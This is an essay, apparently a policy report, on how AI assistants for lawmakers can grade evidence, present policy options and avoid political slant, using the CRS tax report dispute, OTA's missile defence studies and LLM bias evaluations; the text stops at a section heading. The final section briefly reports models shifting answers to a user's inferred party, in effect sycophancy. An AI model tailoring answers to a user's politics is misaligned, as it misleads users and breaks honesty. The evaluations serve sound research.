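The best documented fight over the content of a CRS report began on 14 September 2012 with *Taxes and the Economy* (Hungerford, 2012), which examined whether changes in the top US tax rates since 1945 were associated with changes in economic growth. The presidential election was seven weeks away, and top tax rates were a major difference between the candidates, as Taylor noted in *Marginal tax rates and U.S. growth*, a journal article on the study's flaws.

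The top marginal rate is the tax on the last dollar of ordinary income that the highest earners receive. It fell from 94% in 1945 to 35% in 2012. Hungerford compared this rate and the top rate on capital gains with four measures of the economy: private saving, investment, productivity growth, and growth in real GDP per person. He plotted the figures and ran regressions, which estimate how two quantities move together while holding others constant. For GDP growth, he held population growth, the share of people with degrees, and federal spending constant. He mostly used year-to-year changes, because two series that both trend over time can look related when they are not.

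Neither tax rate had a statistically significant association with any of the four measures. Hungerford did find that the richest 0.1% of families received a larger share of income when top rates were lower. Their share rose from 4.2% in 1945 to 12.3% in 2007. He suggested that top tax rates might have little to do with the size of the economy but something to do with how income is distributed.

The growth estimate was very imprecise. In the regression table in Hungerford's reissued version, the coefficient for the top marginal rate is −0.0992, with a standard error of 0.1026. The coefficient applies to the change in 1 − *t*, the share of the last dollar that the taxpayer keeps when the top rate is *t*.

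Congress was then considering letting the top rate rise from 35% to 39.6%, which would lower 1 − *t* by 0.046. Multiplying −0.046 by −0.0992 gives growth about 0.5 percentage points *higher* in that year. Two standard errors either way give a range from about 0.5 points lower to 1.4 points higher. Growth per person had averaged less than 1% a year in the 2000s, so the half-point loss that the data could not rule out would have been large.

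### The objections

The Tax Foundation, a tax policy group, objected that Hungerford had looked only at the year in which a rate changed. The objection is strong, because businesses take one to five years to add equipment in response to a tax cut and up to ten to add buildings. The foundation estimated that a one-year window therefore misses about 95% of the effect.

The group also complained that he had not held other factors constant. That was overstated, since he had controlled for several. But he had left out monetary policy. When President Reagan's tax cuts began in 1981, the Federal Reserve was tightening monetary policy to stop inflation, and the resulting recession could easily have hidden any benefit from the cuts.

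The Joint Economic Committee Republicans' *Historical Tax Rates* (2012) questioned using the top rate at all. When it was above 90%, it generally applied to income over $200,000, and taxpayers with incomes that high reported only about 1% of all income. By 2007, taxpayers subject to the top rate reported 18%, while the average tax on an additional dollar of income across all taxpayers had stayed close to 24%. So fast growth in the 1950s is poor evidence about what a high top rate would do today.

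These objections show that Hungerford's data were more limited than a quick reader of his summary might think, but they don't show that a higher top rate would slow growth.

### The withdrawal and the reissue

Roll Call's *Emails Reveal GOP Concerns About Withdrawn CRS Tax Rate Report* reports that on 26 September an aide to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, told a senior CRS official that the paper was so flawed "that a retraction should be considered" and complained that partisans were using it. A CRS official wrote to a colleague, "Now they are asking for the report to come down." CRS withdrew the paper on 28 September.

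In a letter published in Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Levin Requests Explanation on Pulled CRS Report* (2012), Representative Sander Levin, a Democrat, demanded to know who had decided to pull the report and why. Mazanec replied that CRS had never withdrawn a report "solely at the direction" of a congressional office. Citing confidentiality, she would not say whether any office had asked.

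CRS reissued the report in mid-December with the same conclusion and more careful wording:

| Subject | September 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "attempts to clarify" | "attempts to explore" |
| Link between top rates and growth | "There is not conclusive evidence" | "This analysis finds no conclusive evidence" |
| People who pay the top rates | "the very rich" | "the highest income taxpayers" |
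| Tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 | "Bush tax cuts" | "Bush-era tax cuts" |
| Research finding that taxes barely change how much people work | "substantial evidence" | "Some of the evidence", with opposing studies cited |

Hungerford also added a section on methods and warned that correlation does not show causation. He tested the tax rates with delays of three and five years, added a measure of monetary policy, and checked whether the relationship had changed after 1980, when more income was concentrated at the top. None of this changed the result. He added an economist's argument that others had exaggerated the rise in inequality, and dropped a theory that politicians had rewritten the rules to benefit the few.

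Most of these changes improved the report. The tests for delayed effects address part of the Tax Foundation's objection, but Hungerford reported only that the results were not significant and didn't give the range of effects consistent with them. "This analysis finds" is more accurate than "there is" because one study doesn't cover all the evidence. The change to "Bush-era" was mostly a courtesy. A CRS spokeswoman said in *CRS Works on Its Word Choice* (Clark, 2012) that word choice, qualified claims, documentation and tone were all part of producing objective analysis.

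That is a fair defence of the edits, but it does little to justify the withdrawal, since CRS could have left the original up with a note that a revision was coming. Instead, Congress went without the report for eleven weeks, including the election.

Both parties then claimed victory, according to Roll Call's *Both Sides Claim Victory in CRS Revision of Tax Report*. Senator Orrin Hatch's spokeswoman praised CRS for listening. Representative Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that CRS had "put a stake in the heart" of the argument that small increases in top rates hurt growth, but Hungerford's estimates were far too imprecise to refute that argument.

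### The case for each rule

A research service is useful only if both parties use it. Even sound conclusions may disappoint one party more often than the other on some subjects, and that party may stop asking or cut the service's budget. Legislators can get conclusions from any think tank, but they have a harder time finding someone both sides trust to describe their positions fairly. Experts also make mistakes, and analysts can avoid giving a wrong verdict by not giving one. This risk of error is a stronger reason for neutrality in an AI assistant, because its mistakes and political slant can reach many offices at once.

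Neutrality protects a research agency less than it seems to. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to recommend policies, and Congress abolished it anyway. A former Congressional Research Service analyst told the Federation of American Scientists that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) do not follow a neutrality standard. Both still exist, although members who disliked CBO's estimate for a health care bill in 2017 proposed outsourcing its work.

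Accounts conflict on what happened to CRS in the 1990s. The R Street Institute article says Congress never axed its budget, while First Branch Forecast reports that Speaker Newt Gingrich cut its staff by more than 20%. Neither says that a conclusion in a CRS report led to cuts.

The best argument for objectivity is that a member without the time or training to check a list of positions will tend to assume the positions are about equally well supported. Advocates will supply positions for free, but they have little reason to admit which of their claims are weak.

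In 1992, for example, GAO estimated that a line-item veto, which lets a president strike out individual spending items, could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Senator Robert Byrd asked Fisher to check the estimate. Using the same data, Fisher put the savings at $2–3 billion at most, and the head of GAO then conceded that the savings could have been close to zero. If Fisher had written a strictly neutral memo, Byrd would have learned only that estimates varied.

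An unhelpful service also loses its users. At the 2019 hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren said she had asked CRS for a quick comparison of several Medicare for All bills. After a long back-and-forth, CRS told her office it couldn't do one, and she posted a comparison from Vox instead.

Objectivity is the better rule when evidence or law can answer a question, and neutrality is better when the question is a choice between values. Trust matters in both cases, because even a sound conclusion can put off half its readers if it is written in loaded language.

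### A rule for each kind of question

| Kind of question | Should the assistant conclude? | How should it state confidence? | What should it leave to the lawmaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Yes | Plainly, with a date and source | What to do about the fact |
| Contested evidence | Yes, provisionally | Strength of the evidence, likely size of the effect, best reason for doubt | How much proof to require before acting |
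| Legal judgment | Yes, with the most likely reading | "Likely" or "unlikely", with the deciding text and the best opposing reading | Whether the law is good and the legal risk worth taking |
| Forecast | Yes, with a range | The range and the assumptions that matter most | Which risks to accept |
| Value choice | No | Only for the factual consequences of each choice | The choice itself |

People will disagree about which facts are settled. One workable test is to treat a fact as settled if the official record establishes it, or if experts who disagree about the policy agree on it. The Joint Economic Committee Republicans rejected Hungerford's reasoning, but they agreed with him that the top rate had fallen dramatically while growth showed no matching trend. An assistant can state that without hedging and be cautious only when interpreting it.

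A language model can write a weak claim as smoothly as a strong one, so readers can't judge the strength of contested evidence by how confident the assistant sounds. The assistant should point to features of the evidence that readers can check, such as the number of studies, their precision and whether the critics' tests changed the result.

Legal writers often hedge without telling the reader how likely something is. The 2006 memo's phrase "does not seem to be as well-grounded" could mean that the administration would narrowly lose in court or that it had almost no case. According to Grimmett, the memo also found it "unlikely" that Congress had authorised the surveillance. That wording is much more useful to a member deciding what to do.

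GAO's $70 billion estimate depended on how presidents would use the veto. The head of GAO later acknowledged that a president might back members' pet projects in return for their votes, so spending could rise. If GAO had stated what it assumed about presidents, Byrd could have questioned the estimate without commissioning a second study.

Even on a value choice, the assistant can judge which options serve a goal the lawmaker has stated. Fisher could tell Ervin which amendments strengthened Congress because Ervin had already decided that he wanted to strengthen it. An assistant should help a member with the opposite goal with the same care.

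### Questions that mix fact and value

Most questions from lawmakers combine several kinds of question. If a member asks whether the top tax rate is too low, the assistant should report what a higher rate would probably do to revenue, growth and the distribution of income. It should then say that the rest of the answer depends on how much the member values each of these.

"Would a higher top rate hurt the economy?" is harder because it sounds entirely factual. "Hurt" could refer to total growth, wages or the gap between rich and poor, and the choice of measure can favour one side. Hungerford's remark about the pie encouraged readers to see higher rates as a way to reduce inequality with little loss of growth. But leaving inequality out would have ignored one of the main reasons supporters gave for higher rates. He opened with each side's arguments and tested claims from both, which is a sensible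 way to choose measures. An assistant can do the same and name the measures it has used.

When evidence is weak, members also have to choose where to place the burden of proof. If there is no clear sign of harm but nobody has ruled it out, one member will want to go ahead and another will want to wait. They may agree on all the evidence and differ only about which mistake would be worse, so the assistant shouldn't decide between them.

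Sometimes the right conclusion is that nobody can tell from the available evidence. In 2006, for example, the available evidence probably couldn't show whether the surveillance programme had prevented attacks, because the relevant facts were secret. But an assistant should give that answer only after looking for evidence and explaining what is missing, because otherwise it could avoid every controversial question by saying the evidence is unclear.

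### Three draft answers on top tax rates

Suppose that a member had asked an assistant in December 2012 whether letting the top rate rise from 35% to 39.6% would slow economic growth. (An assistant answering now would need to look for newer studies.) The first draft only lists positions:

> Supporters of lower tax rates argue that they encourage work, saving and investment, while supporters of higher rates argue that the government needs the revenue and that inequality has grown. Economists disagree about the effect on growth.

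All of this is true, but the member almost certainly knew it already. The second draft overclaims:

> No. Sixty-five years of data prove that top tax rates have no effect on growth. The economy boomed in the 1950s, when the top rate was above 90%, so Congress can raise the rate without any economic cost.

This draft treats a failure to find an effect as proof that none exists, and it ignores how little income was taxed at the 90% rate. A confident "yes" would be no better. The Tax Foundation, for example, called the effect of top rates on GDP "measurably large" without giving a figure.

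The third draft grades the evidence:

> Raising the top tax rate would probably not slow growth by much, but the evidence is weak. A CRS study of 1945–2010 found no clear link between top rates and growth, either immediately or after three or five years. Its estimates are imprecise, so growth could still fall by about half a percentage point in the first year. Studies of broad tax cuts find either no effect on growth or a small to modest gain, and this increase would affect far fewer people. It would raise about $49 billion in 2013, or 0.3% of GDP. The main reason for doubt is that the top rate applies to much more income now than in the 1950s, so the older data may understate the effect. Whether the revenue is worth that risk is your decision.

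An economist could reasonably dispute "probably not by much", but she could see the evidence behind the judgement and say where it goes wrong. The opening sentence contains the conclusion and the warning because an aide may copy only that sentence into a briefing. A member who opposed the tax increase should get the same opening sentence as one who supported it.

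## How should policy options be chosen and presented?

An AI assistant should give lawmakers a wide range of options, including leaving the law unchanged, compare them on the same criteria, and leave the choice to the lawmaker. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked roughly this way for most of its existence. But whoever writes the list of options decides what the reader will consider, and OTA's dispute over missile defence shows how much an analyst's framing of the question matters.

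### How OTA produced its options

The 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), reprinted in the office's *The OTA Legacy*, required it to identify alternative ways of carrying out a programme and also "alternative programs for achieving requisite goals". If a city wants less traffic, two kinds of bus are different methods of carrying out one programme, while a charge for driving into the centre is a different programme. Anyone who lists only buses as options is assuming that the city should buy them.

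A full assessment took one to two years. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, which preserves OTA's account of its own work, and Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, describe the main steps:

1. OTA staff talked to a committee about what it needed, and the chair made a formal request, usually together with the senior member of the minority.
2. Staff checked that OTA had the resources and that both parties were interested, and the director submitted a proposal.
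3. A board of members of Congress from both parties decided whether to go ahead. It asked, among other things, whether the issue offered significant policy options.
4. OTA appointed an advisory panel of 12 to 20 experts and interested parties, such as companies, unions and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times. OTA wanted its members to disagree and made no attempt to bring them to a consensus.
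5. Staff collected data, held workshops and paid outside contractors to study particular questions.
6. Staff wrote a draft.
7. As many as 100 outsiders reviewed it. Staff decided which criticisms to accept, but they had to send the director and the board a memo listing the main ones and OTA's responses.
8. The board authorised release, and OTA sent the report to the committee and then to the public.

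Contractors were originally supposed to do most of OTA's work. Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the contractors' reports were too technical for committee staff to use, so OTA's own staff took over the writing.

An AI assistant can imitate much of this in a few minutes. It can read the bills, testimony and published studies, and a second model can criticise the draft. The advisory panel is harder to replace, because a utility executive at a meeting may raise a problem that nobody has written down.

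The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) method had weaknesses even when staff followed it. A Senate aide told Warner that OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators to request studies, so it had some influence over which questions it was asked. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), five staff members reviewed 18 of the agency's reports and listed the analysis of options among the reports' weak points. Some reports buried the options so deeply that the reviewers could hardly find them. Most congressional staff they interviewed had time to read only the summary, so an option deep in a report was of little use to them. The same is true of an option deep in a chatbot's answer.

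### Why OTA stopped recommending

OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, but after that it described the likely consequences of each option instead. Blair says the agency "saw the writing on the wall that that was probably a mistake". A recommendation would also have needed information from outside the assessment, since a choice of policy depends on values as well as on what a technology can do.

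Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor quoted in the Congressional Research Service's history of OTA, gave a simpler reason. The National Academies, the main US scientific academies, generally bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do. But many members, Peha wrote, don't want to be told what to do. They want someone they trust to set out the pros and cons so they can decide for themselves.

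The political scientist Bruce Bimber thought OTA's restraint was mainly a way to survive. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), he contrasted OTA with experts in the executive branch, who answer to one president and can benefit from helping him win. OTA answered to two chambers, two parties and many committees. Siding with one would have made enemies of the others, so OTA learned to keep its own preferences out of its reports. On this account, its analysts could have had strong opinions as long as both parties kept finding the work useful.

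Roger Pielke, another political scientist, described a similar role as an ideal. His book *The Honest Broker* (2007) compares advising to helping a visitor decide where to eat. An advocate names one restaurant, while an honest broker describes the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose one to suit his own tastes and budget. The broker widens the range of choice, or at least makes it clearer, and the advocate narrows it. Pielke also described a "science arbiter", who answers a decision maker's factual questions but doesn't discuss what to do about the answers.

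### The objection that every list steers

In a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars that the Congressional Research Service also quotes, Richard Sclove argued that OTA sometimes helped to create a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Somebody has to decide what is relevant and which criteria to use, and those decisions involve values. Blair partly concedes the point. He says some people would argue that readers could infer a recommendation from how OTA presented the consequences, although he doesn't think OTA intended this.

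This objection is a problem for both Bimber and Pielke. If neutrality is a survival strategy, as Bimber holds, a list of options is good enough when no powerful member complains about it. But both parties may be glad to leave out an option that would hurt companies they both depend on, and then no member will complain. Pielke's broker is supposed to widen the choice, but a visitor to a town with three hundred restaurants is no better off hearing about all of them. The broker has to pick ten, and the aim of widening the choice doesn't help him decide which ones.

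Sclove is right that no list of options is strictly neutral. Analysts still have reason not to recommend one, because a recommendation depends on all the same choices about relevance and criteria and adds a judgement about what matters most. It is better to choose options by a rule that readers can see, and to tell them what the rule excluded.

### The missile defence dispute

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme widely known as Star Wars. One of its main ideas was to use lasers and other new weapons, many of them in space, to destroy Soviet missiles in the first few minutes of flight.

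OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who later became secretary of defence, to write a background paper. Unlike a full assessment, a background paper did not need the board's approval. The director could also spend up to $30,000 without its approval, and this paper cost $29,700. When Carter was about halfway through, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked OTA to publish the paper in time for a hearing in April 1984.

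Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, judged the prospects of a perfect or near-perfect defence to be "so remote", he wrote, that they "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". He gave four reasons:

- Cities are so concentrated and fragile that even a few warheads would do terrible damage.
- The Soviet Union could counter every proposed weapon well enough to get some missiles through.
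- It would almost certainly make the effort.
- Missile defences do nothing about bombers and cruise missiles.

He was more cautious about defences that would stop only some missiles. He listed the benefits supporters hoped for, such as protecting US missile silos, and the harms critics expected, such as a Soviet defence that would make American missiles less effective in turn. He wrote that the public would need a precise statement of such a system's goal to judge it, and that the administration's goal remained unclear.

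The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three experts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. In November, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Warner's attack, in which he accused at least one OTA division of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis. He also claimed that the paper had revealed secrets, that Carter had links to a group opposed to missile defence, and that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to it.

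Some of these charges were stronger than others. An expert's earlier opinion doesn't make his physics wrong, and Warner mostly referred readers to other people's lists of technical errors. His complaint about the reviewers is stronger. Carter thanked one of them, the retired general Glenn Kent, for help with the paper, so Kent was an odd choice to review it independently. Warner was also right that people mistook a consultant's background paper for OTA's official view. Gibbons had encouraged this by reading large parts of it aloud at the hearing.

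Warner wanted advisory panels to be able to veto all or part of a report they considered biased. That would have let a determined faction suppress findings it disliked. His better proposals included printing panel members' dissents and the comments of the agency concerned.

The Office of Technology Assessment followed its normal method for its full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). The 21-member panel included Carter, executives from companies such as Lockheed and Martin Marietta, and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had co-signed a letter criticising Carter's paper. Warner, writing during the study, counted about four opponents of SDI on the panel for every sympathiser.

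The assessment set out the case for SDI and the case against it, each in four numbered points, and gave Congress five research programmes to choose from:

- SDI as the administration proposed it, aiming for a decision on development in the 1990s;
- early deployment of the technology already available;
- research aimed at deployment in the early to mid-1990s;
- research on advanced technology with less money and less urgency;
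- a cheaper mixture of advanced research and older technology, to be ready if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences.

OTA then compared how the programmes would affect that treaty and arms control. Early deployment, for example, would probably end the treaty, while the two cheaper programmes would put less strain on it. OTA didn't say which programme was best, but it did conclude that protecting the whole US population appeared "impossible to achieve if the Soviets are determined to deny it to us", and added that the administration seemed to agree. OTA's technical conclusion was close to Carter's, but it left out his advice about what should guide national policy.

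Congress then ordered a study of whether SDI was feasible, whether it would survive an attack and whether anyone could write its software. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously, and defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance. The same finding included SDI officials' reply that the software problems were manageable. The options for Congress ranged from developing whatever was ready for the early 1990s to returning to the research programme that preceded SDI.

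The press reported the finding as stronger than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail, but the finding could also have described a 20% chance of failure, which is large enough to take seriously. A number, or even a rough range, would have been harder to misreport. Careful presentation also didn't satisfy opponents. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, said in 1988 that OTA had been "obsessed" with proving SDI wrong almost since Reagan announced it.

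Blair, who worked at OTA at the time, denies that its reports were partisan. He says that Carter's paper addressed the narrow technical question of whether SDI would work, and that the evidence was pretty clear that SDI as first envisaged would not. He also doubts that the dispute was the main reason Congress later closed OTA.

Blair's reply defends the finding well but not the whole sentence. Whether lasers can stop nearly every Soviet missile is a technical question, but technical analysis can't settle whether a remote chance of success should guide national policy. Someone might think that even a small chance of ending the nuclear threat justified years of research.

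The answer to "Would it work?" also depends on the goal. By 1988 the SDI organisation was telling OTA that it had never aimed at a leakproof shield. A system that let through a tenth of the Soviet warheads would not protect American cities, but it might make a Soviet general much less sure that an attack would succeed. Supporters and critics could agree on how many warheads would get through and still disagree about whether the system "worked". Reagan's speech had given Carter good reason to test the more ambitious goal, but a reader who saw only the headline judgement would not have known that there was another.

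### What experiments show about lists and wording

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on wording. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of 152 people, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 people read about the same programmes described by deaths, and only 22% chose the certain one, under which 400 people would die.

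The way policy options are presented can affect politicians' choices. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. Framing strongly affected the risks politicians were willing to take. Politicians were also more inclined than citizens to stick with a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

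Defaults can have large effects too. In a 2003 study, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed in, close to the 79% who agreed when there was no default. In a legislature, the default is current law, which continues if a bill fails. An assistant can't remove that default, but it can include the drawbacks of current law when it presents the options.

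Omitted options may be the most serious problem for an assistant, because readers are bad at noticing them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its branches, including the ignition system. The missing causes should have raised "all other problems" to 46.8%, but people put only 14.0% there and mostly spread the rest over the causes they could see. The researchers also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, so an assistant could give an idea extra weight by listing two versions of it.

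The order of a list usually has a smaller effect. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that candidates listed first on the ballot in California local elections won about four to five percentage points more often than they would have if order had no effect. A senator reading five options with an aide is presumably harder to sway than a voter facing a list of unfamiliar names. Still, an assistant that always put the same kind of policy first could slightly influence hundreds of offices.

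AI models can also be sensitive to the order of options. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two similar answers was better, then asked again with the answers swapped. It gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Current models are much more capable, but a developer should repeat this test before letting a model cut twenty options down to five.

A model's slant can also influence what its users write and think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their own views had shifted towards it. This is the closest of these experiments to an aide using a chatbot, though the participants were members of the public and the assistant suggested sentences,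 not policies.

### A procedure for an assistant

OTA's experience and these experiments suggest seven steps:

1. State the goal and whose it is. "The sponsor wants to keep household bills down" is much better than "the goal is a fair system", which hides the disagreement.
2. Include no change, and describe what will probably happen under current law as carefully as the effects of any new policy.
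3. Draw options from bills and testimony on all sides, and look for different programmes as well as different methods. Then check whether anyone affected was missing from the hearing.
4. Apply the same criteria to every option. If the assistant gives the cost of one option, it should give the cost of all of them or say that it can't.
5. Show who gains and who pays, since a policy with a small average cost may be very expensive for a few people.
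6. Say what the list leaves out and why. When the Defense Department refused to clear three chapters of the 1988 study, the Office of Technology Assessment printed their tables of contents and summarised their main conclusions, so readers at least knew what was missing.
7. Vary the order between requests, and give options descriptive names instead of numbers so that two offices can still compare their lists.

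Varying the order of options keeps the same one from always benefiting from being listed first, but it doesn't protect an individual reader, who still sees one option first. Sorting options from mild to drastic looks more natural, but it draws attention to the middle. Henry Kissinger joked that officials could get the answer they wanted by offering a choice of nuclear war, present policy or surrender. An assistant that pads a list with absurd alternatives is in effect making a recommendation.

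### Who should pay for the grid that data centres need?

Suppose a bill would make data centres pay in advance for the power lines and substations they need, and a member asks an assistant for alternatives. The sponsor's stated goal is to protect other customers from higher electricity bills, while data centre companies mainly want to connect quickly.

This example uses invented figures and ignores interest to keep the arithmetic simple. The local utility has to spend $600 million on new equipment, which it recovers in equal amounts over 20 years. Under current rules, every customer pays according to use. The data centres use 40% of the electricity, so they would pay $240 million over 20 years and everyone else would pay $360 million. If the data centres closed after five years, they would have paid only $60 million.

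| Option | Who gains most | Cost to others if the data centres stay 20 years | Cost to others if they close after 5 years | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract: data centres pay the full yearly cost for at least 12 years | Other customers | $0 | $240 million | Others still bear some risk of closure |
| No change: all customers share the cost by use | Data centres | $360 million | $540 million | Others pay for equipment built mainly for data centres |
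| Public funding: the government pays | Data centres and the utility's other customers | $600 million, from taxpayers | $600 million, from taxpayers | People who live far away have to pay |
| Payment in advance: the bill | Other customers | $0 | $0 | Some data centres may go elsewhere, taking jobs and tax revenue |
| Flexible connection: data centres cut their use at busy times, halving the new equipment | Data centres that can pause work | $180 million | $270 million | Some computing has to wait |

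The long contract looks as good as the bill unless the data centres close early. If they did, they would still have to pay $30 million a year through the twelfth year, $360 million in total, and other customers would owe the remaining $240 million. An assistant that showed only the 20-year column would leave out the main reason to prefer payment in advance.

The table still favours the sponsor's view of the problem, because both columns measure what other customers pay. Data centre companies would point out that large customers also help to pay for the existing grid, which can lower everyone else's bills, and that new lines may make the supply more reliable for the whole area. The assistant should estimate those benefits for every option or say that the table leaves them out. It should also show how long each option would take, since the companies care most about that. If the member's only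 goal is to protect other customers from the cost of the new equipment, the assistant can say that payment in advance does this best. It shouldn't say so to a member who hasn't chosen between cheaper bills and faster connections.

### A simple measure of coverage

A legislature could check such a list by comparing it with the positions that witnesses took at the committee's hearings:

Coverage = positions that the option set represents ÷ all distinct positions in the testimony

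Suppose that 20 witnesses testified on the data centre bill and took eight positions between them:

| Position | Witnesses | In the option set? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | Yes |
| Payment in advance | 4 | Yes |
| Long contract | 3 | Yes |
| Flexible connection | 2 | Yes |
| Public funding | 2 | Yes |
| Data centres must build their own power plants | 2 | No |
| A pause on new data centres | 1 | No |
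| Leave the matter to local governments | 1 | No |

The option set represents five of the eight positions, so its coverage is 62.5%. The assistant should name the other three and explain why it left them out. It might say that power plants are a separate issue from who pays for the lines, that a pause would only postpone the decision about who pays, and that leaving the matter to local governments settles who decides but not who pays. A member who disagrees can ask the assistant to restore any of them.

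The measure can mislead badly because it gives a position with one supporter the same weight as a position with five. If the assistant had listed the three rare positions instead of no change, payment in advance and flexible connection, coverage would still be 62.5%. But the list would omit the two most common positions, which are current law (no change) and the bill itself (payment in advance), and the share of witnesses whose position appears on the list would fall from 80% to 45%.

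Counting witnesses instead of positions solves that problem but lets committees influence the score. Committees choose their witnesses, and the majority usually invites more of them, so a chair could raise the score of a favoured policy by inviting five people to support it. The count would also give little weight to the only witness for a pause, who might represent thousands of households near the proposed site. An assistant should therefore report both percentages and print the omitted positions next to them.

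Neither percentage reflects positions that no witness took, or whether the assistant described the options it included fairly. Someone also has to decide what counts as a distinct position. If the assistant treated 10-year and 12-year contracts as two positions and listed both, its coverage would rise to six out of nine, or about 67%, without giving the member any more real choice.

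## Can an AI model treat political opponents alike?

An AI model can treat political opponents almost alike when both ask for the same kind of work. It is less reliable when nobody has told it which side to take, and its answers can change a lot when it knows the user's party. Researchers measure political slant in several ways, and the same company's models can look balanced on one test and heavily slanted on another.

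### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, uses responses to 62 statements to place the respondent on an economic scale and a social scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models this test and two sets of questions from Pew, a US polling organisation. All six leaned left on all three. On 1,540 questions that Pew had also asked the public, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57–63% of the time.

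Questionnaire scores are unstable, though. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) sampled 300 versions of the Political Compass Test for eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores varied considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. A bigger problem for a legislature is that aides ask chatbots for memos and rarely for their opinions, and a model that agrees with a wealth tax on a questionnaire might still write a fair memo about one.

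### Ratings by readers of both parties

For *Measuring perceived slant* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Across 180,126 judgements, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats shared that view. They saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. Readers found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

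When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and readers saw less slant in them. This improvement takes little effort, but ambivalence can also be a fault. On a question that evidence can answer, the same instruction might push an assistant back towards the lists of positions that critics of neutrality at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) complained about.

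Readers can also judge only what is on the page, so most won't notice if a polite, balanced-looking answer leaves out the best study on one side. They may also see a true statement as partisan. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics were trade-offs between values. That is a fair defence, but it means the ratings provide little evidence about how models handle a budget estimate or a point of law.

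### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test is closer to office work. The tester asks a model to do two tasks that differ only in political side, such as writing an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and writing one defending the Republicans', and compares the results.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One of Anthropic's own models graded whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Refusals, which the grader counted separately, ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

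Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade its own products, which invites some suspicion. It checked the grades with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 also sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

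The ranking of companies is even less reliable. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual standing instructions, which tell it to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any standing instructions. All six models are also more than a year old.

The grading rule has a flaw that matters more for legislative research. If the evidence favours one side of a question, an honest model will make a stronger case for that side, and a grader checking for equally strong evidence will mark it down. A legislature that tuned its assistant to this score could make it neutral between the sides when it wanted an objective account of the evidence.

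OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as amplifying the user's anger, presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more fully. The bias scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. The GPT-5 models showed little bias when the question was calm and a moderate amount when it was heated, with heated liberal questions producing the most.

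OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and code, so the figure is nearly useless to someone asking about a tax bill. The test also left out web search, and most of a research assistant's slant may come from its choice of sources.

### Two outside tests from 2026

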